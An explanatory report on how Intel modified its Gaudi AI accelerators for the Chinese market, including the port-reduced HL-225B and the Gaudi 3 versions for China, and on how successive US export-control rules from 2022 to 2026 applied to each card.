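# Intel's Gaudi AI chips for China and the US export controls on them

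## What is Gaudi, and what did the October 2022 rule restrict?

Gaudi is Intel's line of AI accelerators, processors built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for exporting the most capable such chips to China. Intel, like its larger rival Nvidia, altered its product to fit under the limit. It offered Chinese customers a modified Gaudi 2 and later listed two versions of Gaudi 3 for them. The October 2022 rule, which prompted the Gaudi 2 change, restricted chips based on two numbers, the amount of arithmetic a chip could do and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips.

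### The Gaudi line

The first Gaudi chip came from Habana Labs, an Israeli company that Intel bought in December 2019 for about $2 billion. Gaudi 2 followed in 2022 and Gaudi 3 in 2024. Both compete with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), on which most AI developers train their models. In the *Habana Gaudi2 White Paper*, Habana Labs (2022) claimed "performance leadership" for Gaudi 2 over Nvidia's A100, based on its own measurements of how fast each chip trained an image classifier and a language model.

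The generations differ a good deal in size. Intel's own figures come from a conference talk by one of its chip architects, Kaplan (2024), in *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator*:

| | Gaudi | Gaudi 2 | Gaudi 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 60 trillion | 432 trillion | 1,835 trillion |
| Attached memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 2,460 GB/s | 3,670 GB/s |
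| Network links, both directions together | 2 terabits/s | 4.8 terabits/s | 9.6 terabits/s |

The last row shows what is unusual about Gaudi's design. Habana put ordinary Ethernet ports on the chip itself, whereas GPU servers typically rely on proprietary links and separate network cards. Gaudi 2 has 24 such ports. In the standard eight-card server, each card uses 21 ports to connect to the other seven cards, three to each, and the remaining three to connect to other servers. Engineers call links inside a server "scale-up" and links between servers "scale-out".

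According to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026), Intel still sells Gaudi 3 and supports Gaudi 2 but now plans to move to GPUs, starting with Crescent Island, a chip for running models, and continuing in the longer term with Jaguar Shores.

### Why training depends on the links

Training a large model takes more computation than one chip can finish in a useful amount of time, so developers split the work across many chips. The largest cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 AI chips, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

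In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. At each step, every chip computes a correction for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The chips must then average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. If the model is too big for one chip's memory, developers split it across several chips, which must also pass intermediate results to each other during a step.

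Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 10 billion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes, so each chip holds 20 gigabytes of corrections after every step. With eight chips, a common method of averaging, in which the chips pass partial sums round a ring, requires each chip to send about 35 gigabytes and receive the same amount. This takes about 0.12 seconds over links that carry 300 gigabytes a second each way, and about 0.18 seconds at 200 gigabytes a second. If the chip can send while it computes, the difference hardly matters when the arithmetic in a step takes a full second. If the arithmetic takes a tenth of a second, the transfer takes longer than the arithmetic at either speed, so the links limit how fast each step can run.

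Habana Labs made the same point in marketing Gaudi 2, calling the network ports "an essential component" because training usually runs on multiple devices. Engineers can, however, reduce how much data the chips exchange. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on Nvidia chips built to comply with the 2022 rule, and many of its improvements suit limited interconnect bandwidth, according to an analyst cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Slow links therefore hinder training, but how much depends on the model and the skill of the people training it.

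### How a US export control works

Most goods leave the United States without a licence. Of $106.6 billion in US exports to China in 2019, $104.7 billion needed none, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The exceptions for "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, come largely from the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains and enforces the list. Each entry has a code, a technical description and one or more reasons for control, and those reasons determine which destinations require a licence. An exporter whose product fits an entry that restricts the destination must apply for a licence before shipping.

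The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS. Each agency recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Disagreements go to a dispute process, after which BIS records the decision.

The regulations also set whether reviewers consider a licence application case by case, with no presumed outcome, or under a "presumption of denial", which the applicant has to overcome. Before October 2022, that presumption already applied to China for items on the multilateral national-security list that would make a direct and significant contribution to its military, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), a briefing for Congress. The October rule extended it to sales of advanced AI chips to civilian buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the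 Future of AI*, written that month, called the result a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice.

Intel had already been subject to the narrower approach in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped it from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but the university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeon chips. CSIS attributes this to purchases through shell companies.

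### The reasons BIS gave

BIS announced the rule on 7 October 2022, and the part on AI chips took effect on 21 October. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had sent letters to Nvidia and AMD restricting particular products. The rule replaced these company-specific restrictions with performance limits that applied to every seller, including Intel.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote in the rule that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous military systems. It said China also used such computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to conduct AI surveillance of its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". In the bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing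 Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez described the aim as keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

To explain why a Chinese internet company should need a licence, BIS pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research and industry. If the military may end up using a chip sold to a civilian firm, a control based on the buyer's identity is hard to enforce, as the Xeon episode had suggested.

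Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, described two conflicting aims. The United States should no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced chips and should keep "as large of a lead as possible". But BIS also wanted to disrupt trade as little as it could, so it drew the measures narrowly, as the test for chips shows.

### The two-part test

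The rule added an entry numbered 3A090 to the control list. It covered a chip only if the chip met both of these conditions:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second or more; and
- a score of 4,800 or more for operations per second, counted in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security added up all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, so a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second each way counts as 100. It excluded traffic between the chip and its volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so the rule did not limit how fast that memory could be. Without the exclusion, many accelerators would have exceeded the limit of 600 gigabytes a second on memory traffic alone. Even the first Gaudi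 reads and writes its memory at 900 gigabytes a second.

The second condition needs the multiplication because chips work with numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one and takes more circuitry to process, so many accelerators can do about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. A limit on operations alone would give the same chip two different results. Multiplying by the bit length roughly evens this out, as BIS's own example illustrates:

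600 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 4,800

300 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 4,800

Where a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Imagine one that does 250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 700 trillion at 8 bits. Its scores are 4,000 and 5,600, and the second puts it over the line. (In October 2023 BIS gave this product the name "total processing performance".)

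The rule counted operations at the theoretical maximum, with every processing element running at once, and for both speeds it used the highest value the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. A chip's legal status therefore depended on its published specifications, and an exaggerated claim could bring a chip under the control. Some chips can reach higher advertised speeds by skipping the zeros in a table of numbers, but BIS counted only the speed without this shortcut.

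The entry also applied to chips "programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so a maker could not avoid it by shipping a fast chip with a software limit that the customer could undo. Habana's Israeli origins would not have exempted an Intel chip above both limits. Under a foreign direct product rule, the control also covered chips made abroad with certain US technology or software. The restrictions covered Hong Kong from the start and Macau from 17 January 2023, as the bureau confirmed in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023).

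### What followed from "both"

Because a chip had to reach both limits before the entry applied, a maker could stay outside it by lowering either quantity. Four imaginary chips make the point:

| Operations × bit length | Interconnect bandwidth | Covered by 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| 5,000 | 590 GB/s | No |
| 4,790 | 900 GB/s | No |
| 50,000 | 590 GB/s | No |

As the last row shows, a chip with links just below 600 gigabytes a second needed no licence under 3A090, however much arithmetic it could do, because the bandwidth threshold was fixed.

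Chips outside 3A090 still faced some restrictions. BIS created a lower category for chips with at least 8 trillion operations a second or 150 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, but these needed licences on anti-terrorism grounds, for countries such as Iran and North Korea, and not for ordinary sales to China. Separate rules restricted supplies to 28 named Chinese organisations and for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. But a chip that fell below either of 3A090's two limits could generally be sold to a commercial data centre in China without a licence.

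BIS restricted only powerful chips that also had very fast links. CSIS explained at the time that the White House was trying to confine the control to chips meant for networking in data centres and supercomputers. Powerful processors designed to work in individual machines, such as video game consoles, could still go to China. Government sources told CSIS they had assumed that a new chip for China, over one limit but under the other, would take the usual several years to develop.

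CSIS's later review, *Where the Chips Fall*, concluded that BIS had put too much weight on interconnect speed and had underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It also argued that makers could sell chips with "configurable" speeds and adjust them after the sale, but the rule's words "programmable to have" seem aimed at such chips. Makers could still sell chips whose speeds were permanently reduced below the limit. On 7 November 2022 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters, in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), that it was selling the A800 in China. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Intel did the same with a Gaudi 2 card for China, the HL-225B.

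## What did Intel change in the Gaudi 2 it sold to China?

Intel removed three of the 24 Ethernet ports from the HL-225B, its Gaudi 2 card for China, and left the other main specifications unchanged. Removing the ports brought the card's link speed just below 600 gigabytes a second. An ordinary Gaudi 2 uses those three ports to communicate with accelerators in other servers.

### The two datasheets

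Intel (2023) published one datasheet for the ordinary card, the HL-225H, and Intel published another for the HL-225B. They match almost line for line:

| | HL-225H (ordinary) | HL-225B (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | HL-2080 | HL-2080 |
| Programmable cores | 24 | 24 |
| Attached memory | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Power rating | 600 W | 600 W |
| Link to the server's main processor | PCIe Gen 4, 16 lanes | PCIe Gen 4, 16 lanes |
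| Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits/s | 24 | 21 |
| Connections to other Gaudi cards | Direct, or through Ethernet switches | Direct |

Intel's online catalogue entry for the *Habana Gaudi 2 AI Mezzanine Card Datasheet HL-225B* describes the card as "customized to address US regulations". The datasheet states that the card complies with the rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and links to the government's page for them.

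Neither datasheet gives a figure for operations per second, so the evidence that Intel left the chip's computing speed unchanged is indirect. Both cards have the same processor with the same number of cores. Bitton's *habanalabs/gaudi2*, a change to the Linux driver (the software through which the operating system controls the card), added support for a chip called Gaudi2B. It described the chip's functionality as "exactly the same" as the original's, apart from the name shown to the user. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's China-optimized AI processors purportedly move closer to launch*, Gaudi2B is "likely" the HL-225B, and it performs at the same level as the ordinary version.

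The three disabled ports would still have counted under the rule if a customer could switch them back on with software. Intel's datasheet doesn't describe how Intel disabled them, but it attributes the 21 ports to the chip itself, not just the card, and the driver recognises Gaudi2B by a separate hardware revision number. Both details are consistent with Intel making the change before shipping the chip, but they don't prove that the change was irreversible.

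### Why 21 ports

The sums below are a calculation from published figures. Intel has not set out its own in the datasheet.

The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a score of 4,800 for arithmetic and 600 gigabytes a second for links. Gaudi 2 is well over the first limit. Kaplan gives its peak speed as 432 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 865 trillion at 8 bits:

432 × 16 = 6,912

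865 × 8 = 6,920

The two scores differ only by rounding. To get below 4,800, Intel would have had to limit the chip to under 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a cut of about 31%. Every customer would have noticed that, including those with a single card. Because the chip's computing performance was over the limit, whether it needed a licence depended on its links.

A 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet port carries 12.5 gigabytes a second each way, or 25 in total, since the rule counted both directions. The PCIe link to the main processor adds 64 gigabytes a second, according to Kaplan. That link counts toward the total because BIS included traffic with every integrated circuit other than volatile memory.

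| Ethernet ports | Ethernet, both directions | With the PCIe link | Under 600 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s | No |
| 23 | 575 GB/s | 639 GB/s | No |
| 22 | 550 GB/s | 614 GB/s | No |
| 21 | 525 GB/s | 589 GB/s | Yes |

So Gaudi 2 could keep at most 21 ports. The cut reduced its total link bandwidth by about 11%, leaving it less than 2% below the limit.

Intel removed three of the ordinary card's 24 ports, which suggests that it counted the PCIe link towards the rule's threshold of "600 Gbyte/s or more". The 24 ports reach exactly 600 by themselves, so if the link didn't count, removing one port would have been enough. But Intel may have kept 21 for another reason, since a card needs that many ports to reach its neighbours in a standard server.

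The margin is so small that the result also depends on which port speed is used. Each port has two pairs of transmitters and receivers, and Intel rates each pair at 56 gigabits a second. The raw signalling rate is therefore 112 gigabits a second per port, part of which is used for coding and error correction. At that rate, 21 ports and the PCIe link would total 652 gigabytes a second, which is over the limit. But the rule used the transfer rate that the maker claimed in its brochure, and Intel claims 2.1 terabits a second for the 21 ports together, or 100 gigabits a second each.

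Intel had already used the same approach on the Data Center GPU Max 1450, which Intel (2023) called "PRC import friendly" in a product brief. The Max 1450 had the same number of cores and the same memory as the Max 1550, but Intel halved the speed of each of its 16 links, from 53 to 26.5 gigabytes a second, instead of removing any.

### What the three ports were for

In the standard eight-card server, an ordinary Gaudi 2 card has 24 ports, of which 21 connect to the other cards and three connect to sockets on the outside of the server. Habana Labs gives this split for the circuit board that holds the cards, and Intel (2023) repeats it in the datasheet for the complete server.

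The number of ports Intel cut thus matches the number that lead outside the server, so an HL-225B can have every connection within a server that an HL-225H has. Shilov, in *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market*, wrote that Intel had reduced the "scale-up interconnect", meaning the links inside a server, and that this would lower the performance of servers built with the card. But the wiring gives no reason to expect lower performance on work that fits in one server. The eight cards in a server have 768 gigabytes of memory between them, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A Chinese company could often have run such a model for its users, or adjusted it on a modest amount of its own data, without sending anything between servers.

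Intel reduced scale-out, the links between servers. An ordinary eight-card server has 24 outward ports, which plug into Ethernet switches and together carry 300 gigabytes a second each way. One switch can join four servers, or 32 cards, in a rack, and Habana Labs (2023) showed layouts for 128 cards in 16 servers and 512 cards in 64. For the HL-225B, Intel specifies that data bound for another server leaves the accelerator over the PCIe link, passes through a separate network card and takes the same path in reverse at the other end. Intel kept the opening line of the ordinary card's datasheet, which describes the card as "designed for massive scale out in data centers".

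Routing traffic through the PCIe link to a network card did not raise the Gaudi 2's total under the rule. The total of 589 already included the PCIe link, whatever it carried, and the network card was a separate product. Intel could therefore give up the outward ports and still offer customers a way to build clusters.

### How much slower a cluster would be

The answer depends largely on the network cards that the server maker installs. Take the earlier example of a model with 10 billion parameters, where each accelerator holds 20 gigabytes of corrections after every training step, and spread the work over 16 servers of eight cards. An efficient way to average the corrections has three stages:

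1. The eight cards in each server add up their corrections, with each card responsible for an eighth of the total, or 2.5 gigabytes.
2. Each card averages its eighth with the cards in the same position in the other 15 servers. For this it has to send about 4.7 gigabytes out of the server.
3. The cards in each server share the finished eighths with one another.

The first and third stages use the 21 internal ports and together take about 0.13 seconds on either version of the card. Only the second stage differs. An ordinary card sends its 4.7 gigabytes through three ports at a combined 37.5 gigabytes a second, which takes about 0.13 seconds. If a Chinese server maker gave each HL-225B its own network card running at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, the second stage would take about 0.19 seconds, and the whole exchange would take about 0.32 seconds instead of 0.26.

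The server in Intel's datasheet is cheaper, but it has only two network cards, each with two 100-gigabit ports meant for ordinary traffic. If eight accelerators had to share those ports, each would get 6.25 gigabytes a second, and the second stage would take 0.75 seconds, six times as long as on the ordinary card.

These times assume that every link runs at its full rated speed, but a network card reached through PCIe is subject to more sources of delay than a port on the chip. The PCIe link carries at most 32 gigabytes a second in one direction, so even the fastest network card could not take data from the accelerator any faster than that. The link also has to bring in training data and instructions from the main processor. In the ordinary server, customers can reserve it for that traffic.

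Data is delayed further if it stops in the main processor's memory on the way. Intel's *Accelerate Distributed Training Performance Using Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) Peer Direct* describes this copying as the traditional method for first-generation Gaudi cards that communicate through a server's network card. Intel and Amazon's cloud business found that training across several servers ran significantly faster once the network card could read the accelerator's memory directly. Intel's communication software supports both methods and by default uses the most efficient one available. Intel's *Scale-out via Host NIC* gives the order of preference as the accelerator's own ports, then direct transfer through a network card, then transfer through the main processor's memory. An HL-225B server can't use the first option, so its best option is direct transfer through a network card.

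When Habana was selling Gaudi against Nvidia's GPUs, it argued that sending data through separate network cards was inferior. In a post about the first Gaudi on its user forum, Habana Labs wrote that GPU systems need separate network cards that go through PCIe, and that this "could create additional performance bottlenecks". Eitan Medina, Habana's chief operating officer, also said in Electronic Design's *Intel Leverages Habana's AI Chips to Train Self-Driving Cars* that having fewer components made the whole system cheaper for the customer. A Chinese buyer who wanted a cluster lost both advantages and had to buy the extra network cards. The damage seems to have been limited, though, because by Habana's own account its competitors' customers normally sent data between servers through separate network cards, and they trained large models that way.

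### The launch in Beijing

Intel presented Gaudi 2 to the Chinese market in Beijing on 11 July 2023, nine months after BIS announced its rule. Officials in Washington had expected that designing a chip around the limits would take years, but Intel could sell its existing processor with fewer ports.

*Intel Launches AI Accelerator Chip in China* (Li, 2023) named the Chinese server makers Inspur, H3C and xFusion as Intel's partners, and *Intel launches Habana Gaudi 2 deep learning accelerator card for Chinese market* (TechNode, 2023) reported that all three were expected to release servers containing the card. Their role mattered more than it would have for the ordinary version because the choice of network cards now determined how well the accelerators worked together across servers.

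Liang noted in *Intel offers customized AI processors to China* that the launch came while the United States was seeking to tighten its controls on AI chips. An Intel spokesperson told Shilov that the launch continued the company's almost 40 years of supplying China with "innovative yet legally-compliant products", and called the country a "key growth market".

Shilov expected the card to sell despite the missing ports, because Chinese companies could not get enough AI chips of any kind. But he doubted that companies with software written for Nvidia's GPUs would move it to Gaudi. Intel promised in its datasheet that existing models would run "with minimal code changes", and Habana's white paper showed a developer adding two lines to a short program. That program trains a very simple model, so the example shows little about how much work it would take to move a large system that engineers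 have tuned for Nvidia's hardware. Customers in China could buy the HL-225B for only about four months before a new rule, which no longer took link speed into account, ended its sale there.

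## How did later rules catch the China versions?

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from its test and began to judge chips by computing power alone. Gaudi 2 exceeds the new limit no matter how many ports Intel removes. Intel then planned two versions of Gaudi 3 for China, apparently with far less computing power but full memory speed. In April 2025 Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that chips with fast memory needed a licence too. Today Intel needs a licence to sell any Gaudi 2 or Gaudi 3 card to China, and only the ordinary Gaudi 2 seems to have a chance of getting one.

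### October 2023: BIS drops the link test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips outside the 2022 control could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. Its new rule kept the threshold of 4,800, renamed the score total processing performance (TPP), and removed the condition on interconnect bandwidth. From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China.

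Gaudi 2 has a TPP of about 6,920, which is 44% over the limit. The HL-225B has the same TPP, which doesn't depend on the number of ports.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, to stop customers from buying enough smaller chips to match a restricted one. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die (a piece of silicon that does computing rather than storing data) made with "non-planar" transistors, the raised kind found in advanced chips.

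A chip with a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 8. If its maker cuts the design into four, each quarter has a TPP of 1,600, well below 4,800, but its density is still 8 because its area has shrunk by the same factor. BIS set the limits so that each quarter would also need a licence. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* called this kind of design a "chiplet" workaround.

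Entry 3A090 now had two tiers. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, as Gaudi is, they worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Tier | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b | Notify BIS first |
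| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b | Notify BIS first |
| Anything lower | | Outside 3A090 | No licence under this entry |

Officials called the lower-tier chips "gray-zone" chips. A seller had to notify BIS before the first shipment under an order, and BIS and other agencies had 25 days to decide whether to object. If they objected, the seller could not use the exception.

The density limits make it hard for a powerful chip to stay outside the entry. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to keep its density below 1.6, but the machines that print advanced chips can make a single die of only about 858 square millimetres. A chip with one computing die, like Gaudi 2, therefore has to stay below a TPP of 2,400 to avoid the entry altogether. That limit is equivalent to 150 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, about 65% less than Gaudi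 2's 432 trillion. A chip just under the limit still needs a die larger than about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2.

Intel's Linux driver also supports a variant called Gaudi2C, but Intel did not state its purpose. Another version for China is a reasonable guess, because the name follows Gaudi2B, which was probably the HL-225B. The name alone doesn't show how fast the chip was or whether Intel meant to sell it.

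Anyone designing a chip to fit within the new limits also had to allow for further changes. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually".

### The two Gaudi 3 cards for China

In April 2024 Intel published a technical paper on Gaudi 3. Its last table listed five cards and the export market for each. Two of them, the HL-328 and the HL-388, were for China, with a footnote that read "Meeting USG Export Rules to PRC".

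| | HL-325L (ordinary) | HL-328 (China) | HL-338 (ordinary) | HL-388 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Module for an eight-card server | Module for an eight-card server | Card for a standard PCIe slot | Card for a standard PCIe slot |
| Power rating | 900 W | 450 W | 600 W | 450 W |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.7 TB/s | 3.7 TB/s | 3.7 TB/s | 3.7 TB/s |
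| Planned availability | March 2024 | June 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 |

For the China versions of Gaudi 3, Intel seems to have cut the computing power and kept the links, the reverse of what it did with the HL-225B. The table lists the same options for connecting to other cards and servers for the China cards as for the ordinary ones, and BIS's rules no longer gave Intel a reason to reduce them. But an ordinary Gaudi 3 does 1,835 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 29,360, about six times the limit for the upper tier.

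Intel published no computing speed for either China card. Press reports inferred a reduction of about 92% from the export rule, assuming a ceiling of about 150 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which is 8% of the ordinary card's speed. Some reports said the ceiling came from the TPP limit of 4,800, but it gives a TPP of only 2,400 (150 × 16).

The mistake may have come from the official formula. BIS counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, then multiplies the total by two. Chipmakers' datasheets already count them as two operations, so doubling a datasheet figure counts each operation twice.

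A TPP ceiling near 2,400 makes sense for a chip that stays outside 3A090. Gaudi 3 has two computing dies, which together can't exceed about 1,716 square millimetres. To keep its density below 1.6, a chip of that size would need a TPP under about 2,750, or roughly 170 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Disabling part of the processor wouldn't change the area used in this calculation, because BIS counts the whole die.

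But Intel could also have meant to use the notification procedure. A two-die chip with a TPP just under 4,800 could have fallen into the lower tier, and Intel could then have sold it to China unless the government objected. Such a chip would have run at almost 300 trillion operations a second, a cut of about 84%. The phrase "Meeting USG Export Rules" fits either plan. The lower power rating doesn't show which one Intel had in mind, since the memory and links use power too.

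Either card could still have been useful for running models. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip generally has to read all of a model's parameters from memory, and Kaplan wrote that memory bandwidth usually determines how fast a chip can run a language model. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, reading them once at 3.7 terabytes a second takes about 19 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes about 0.9 milliseconds at 150 trillion operations a second and less than 0.1 on an ordinary Gaudi 3. With one user, a card limited to 150 trillion operations a second would therefore be about as fast as an ordinary Gaudi 3, because both would spend most of their time reading from memory.

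A chip can serve several users each time it reads the parameters. With around 20 users, the arithmetic on the slower card would take as long as the reading, and with more users the arithmetic would slow the card down. The card would do 150 trillion operations a second, about a twelfth of the ordinary card's speed, so it would also be much slower at training, which depends more on arithmetic.

Intel wrote the planned launch dates as "Jun '24" and "Sep '24". TweakTown's *Intel rumored to launch cut-down AI chips for China* gave them as 24 June and 24 September, but the "'24" is the year and appears after the month for all five cards in Intel's table.

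These plans don't establish that Intel shipped either card. Kaplan dropped the section with the product table from the March 2025 edition of the paper. The table had also covered the ordinary cards, so its removal alone isn't evidence of a cancellation. The new edition also lowered the ordinary Gaudi 3's stated peak speed from 1,835 to 1,678 trillion operations a second, which reduces its TPP to 26,848.

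### April 2025: memory bandwidth

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited how fast a chip could read its memory. Nvidia used this gap when it developed the H20 for China under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20. It notified Nvidia on 9 April, according to TrendForce (2025).

Intel told its Chinese clients at about the same time that some of its chips would need licences, the Financial Times reported. According to Reuters' *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which summarised that report, a chip would need one if it reached any of these figures:

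- 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth;
- 1,100 gigabytes a second of input-output bandwidth, meaning its links to other chips; or
- 1,700 gigabytes a second for the two together.

The HL-328 and HL-388 have 3,700 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. That is more than two and a half times the first limit, and it exceeds the combined limit even without counting any links. Intel had apparently cut the chips' computing speed to satisfy the 2023 rule, but that made no difference under the new limits. The HL-225B, at about 2,460 gigabytes a second, was also over the first limit, though it already needed a licence because of its TPP.

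Intel would have had to remove much of what made the China cards useful to get under these limits. Gaudi 3 has eight stacks of memory, each supplying about 460 gigabytes a second. With three stacks, a card would have only 48 gigabytes of memory and just under 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The combined limit would then leave about 310 gigabytes a second for links. If BIS counted traffic in both directions, as it had in 2022, this would be enough for the PCIe link to the main processor and three of the chip's 24 Ethernet ports. Intel could instead have kept all eight stacks and slowed them down, but the card would have run models at well under half the speed.

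BIS seems to have imposed the requirement by letter. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) described "is informed" letters, in which BIS privately tells a company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk and therefore need a licence. The stated risk here was that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The law firm named Nvidia and AMD as recipients but did not mention Intel, so the evidence that the requirement applied to Gaudi is Intel's reported message to its clients. Intel did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

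### January 2026: a way to get a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then loosened the rules. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Qualifying chips still need a licence, which BIS can refuse.

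Gaudi 2 is well below both limits. Gaudi 3 is within the memory bandwidth limit, at 3,700 gigabytes a second, but its TPP is too high using either of Intel's speed figures. To comply, Intel would have to reduce the chip's speed to about 1,312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 28% below the 2024 figure and 22% below the 2025 figure.

Such a card would run into the other conditions, however. BIS limited the new policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. It also capped exports of each product to China at half of what the seller had shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in total TPP. If Intel had shipped 10,000 ordinary Gaudi 2 cards to American customers for use there, it could apply to send up to 5,000 to China. A card made only for China would have no US shipments, so its cap would be zero.

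This removes the advantage of a China version under the new policy. The HL-225B is below both technical limits, but Intel designed it for Chinese customers, and without American sales it can't meet the cap. The same is true of the HL-328 and HL-388.

The chips must also ship from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries. TSMC makes Gaudi processors in Taiwan, so Intel would have to bring the cards to the United States first, where an independent American laboratory would test a sample from each batch. Intel would also have to certify that the sale would not delay any American orders for its advanced chips, and show how the buyer would keep military users from accessing the cards over the internet.

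### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company might also buy Gaudi cards for a subsidiary abroad or rent time on someone else's cards. BIS began to address purchases for foreign subsidiaries in October 2023, when it extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It kept the presumption of denial for these buyers in January 2026 and issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries that May.

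On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule on renting chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Intel would now have to apply for a licence before selling Gaudi 3 cards to a data centre in Malaysia with large Chinese customers.

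The law firm said the rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the rule.

The January policy on direct sales appears to still be in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it was bringing remote access into line with its existing controls on physical shipments. It mentioned no change to the review of licences for China.

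### What Intel can sell to China now

As of early December 2026, the position of each card is as follows:

| Card | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudi 2, ordinary (HL-225H) | About 6,920 | 2,460 GB/s | Licence; case-by-case review if Intel meets the conditions |
| Gaudi 2, China version (HL-225B) | About 6,920 | 2,460 GB/s | Licence; presumption of denial without US sales |
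| Gaudi 3, ordinary | 26,848 to 29,360 | 3,700 GB/s | Licence; presumption of denial |
| Gaudi 3, China versions (HL-328, HL-388) | Not published | 3,700 GB/s | Licence under the reported 2025 requirement; no US sales to qualify for case-by-case review |

The first Gaudi is the only one that seems to fall below every limit. It has a TPP of 960 and a memory bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second, but it is two generations old.

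When a Chinese company wants a current Gaudi, the January policy thus lets Intel ask for case-by-case review of the ordinary Gaudi 2, with all 24 ports, but, oddly, not of the card with slower links that Intel built to comply with American rules.

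## What did the controls cost Intel, and what did it argue?

The controls on AI chips have cost Intel little compared with what it earns in China. About a quarter of its revenue comes from China, mostly from ordinary processors that the AI chip rules don't restrict. Gaudi sold poorly everywhere, and Intel attributes its losses on the line to a failure to compete. Intel and its trade association argued that sales to China pay for American research and factories. That argument is reasonable for processors but weak for Gaudi.

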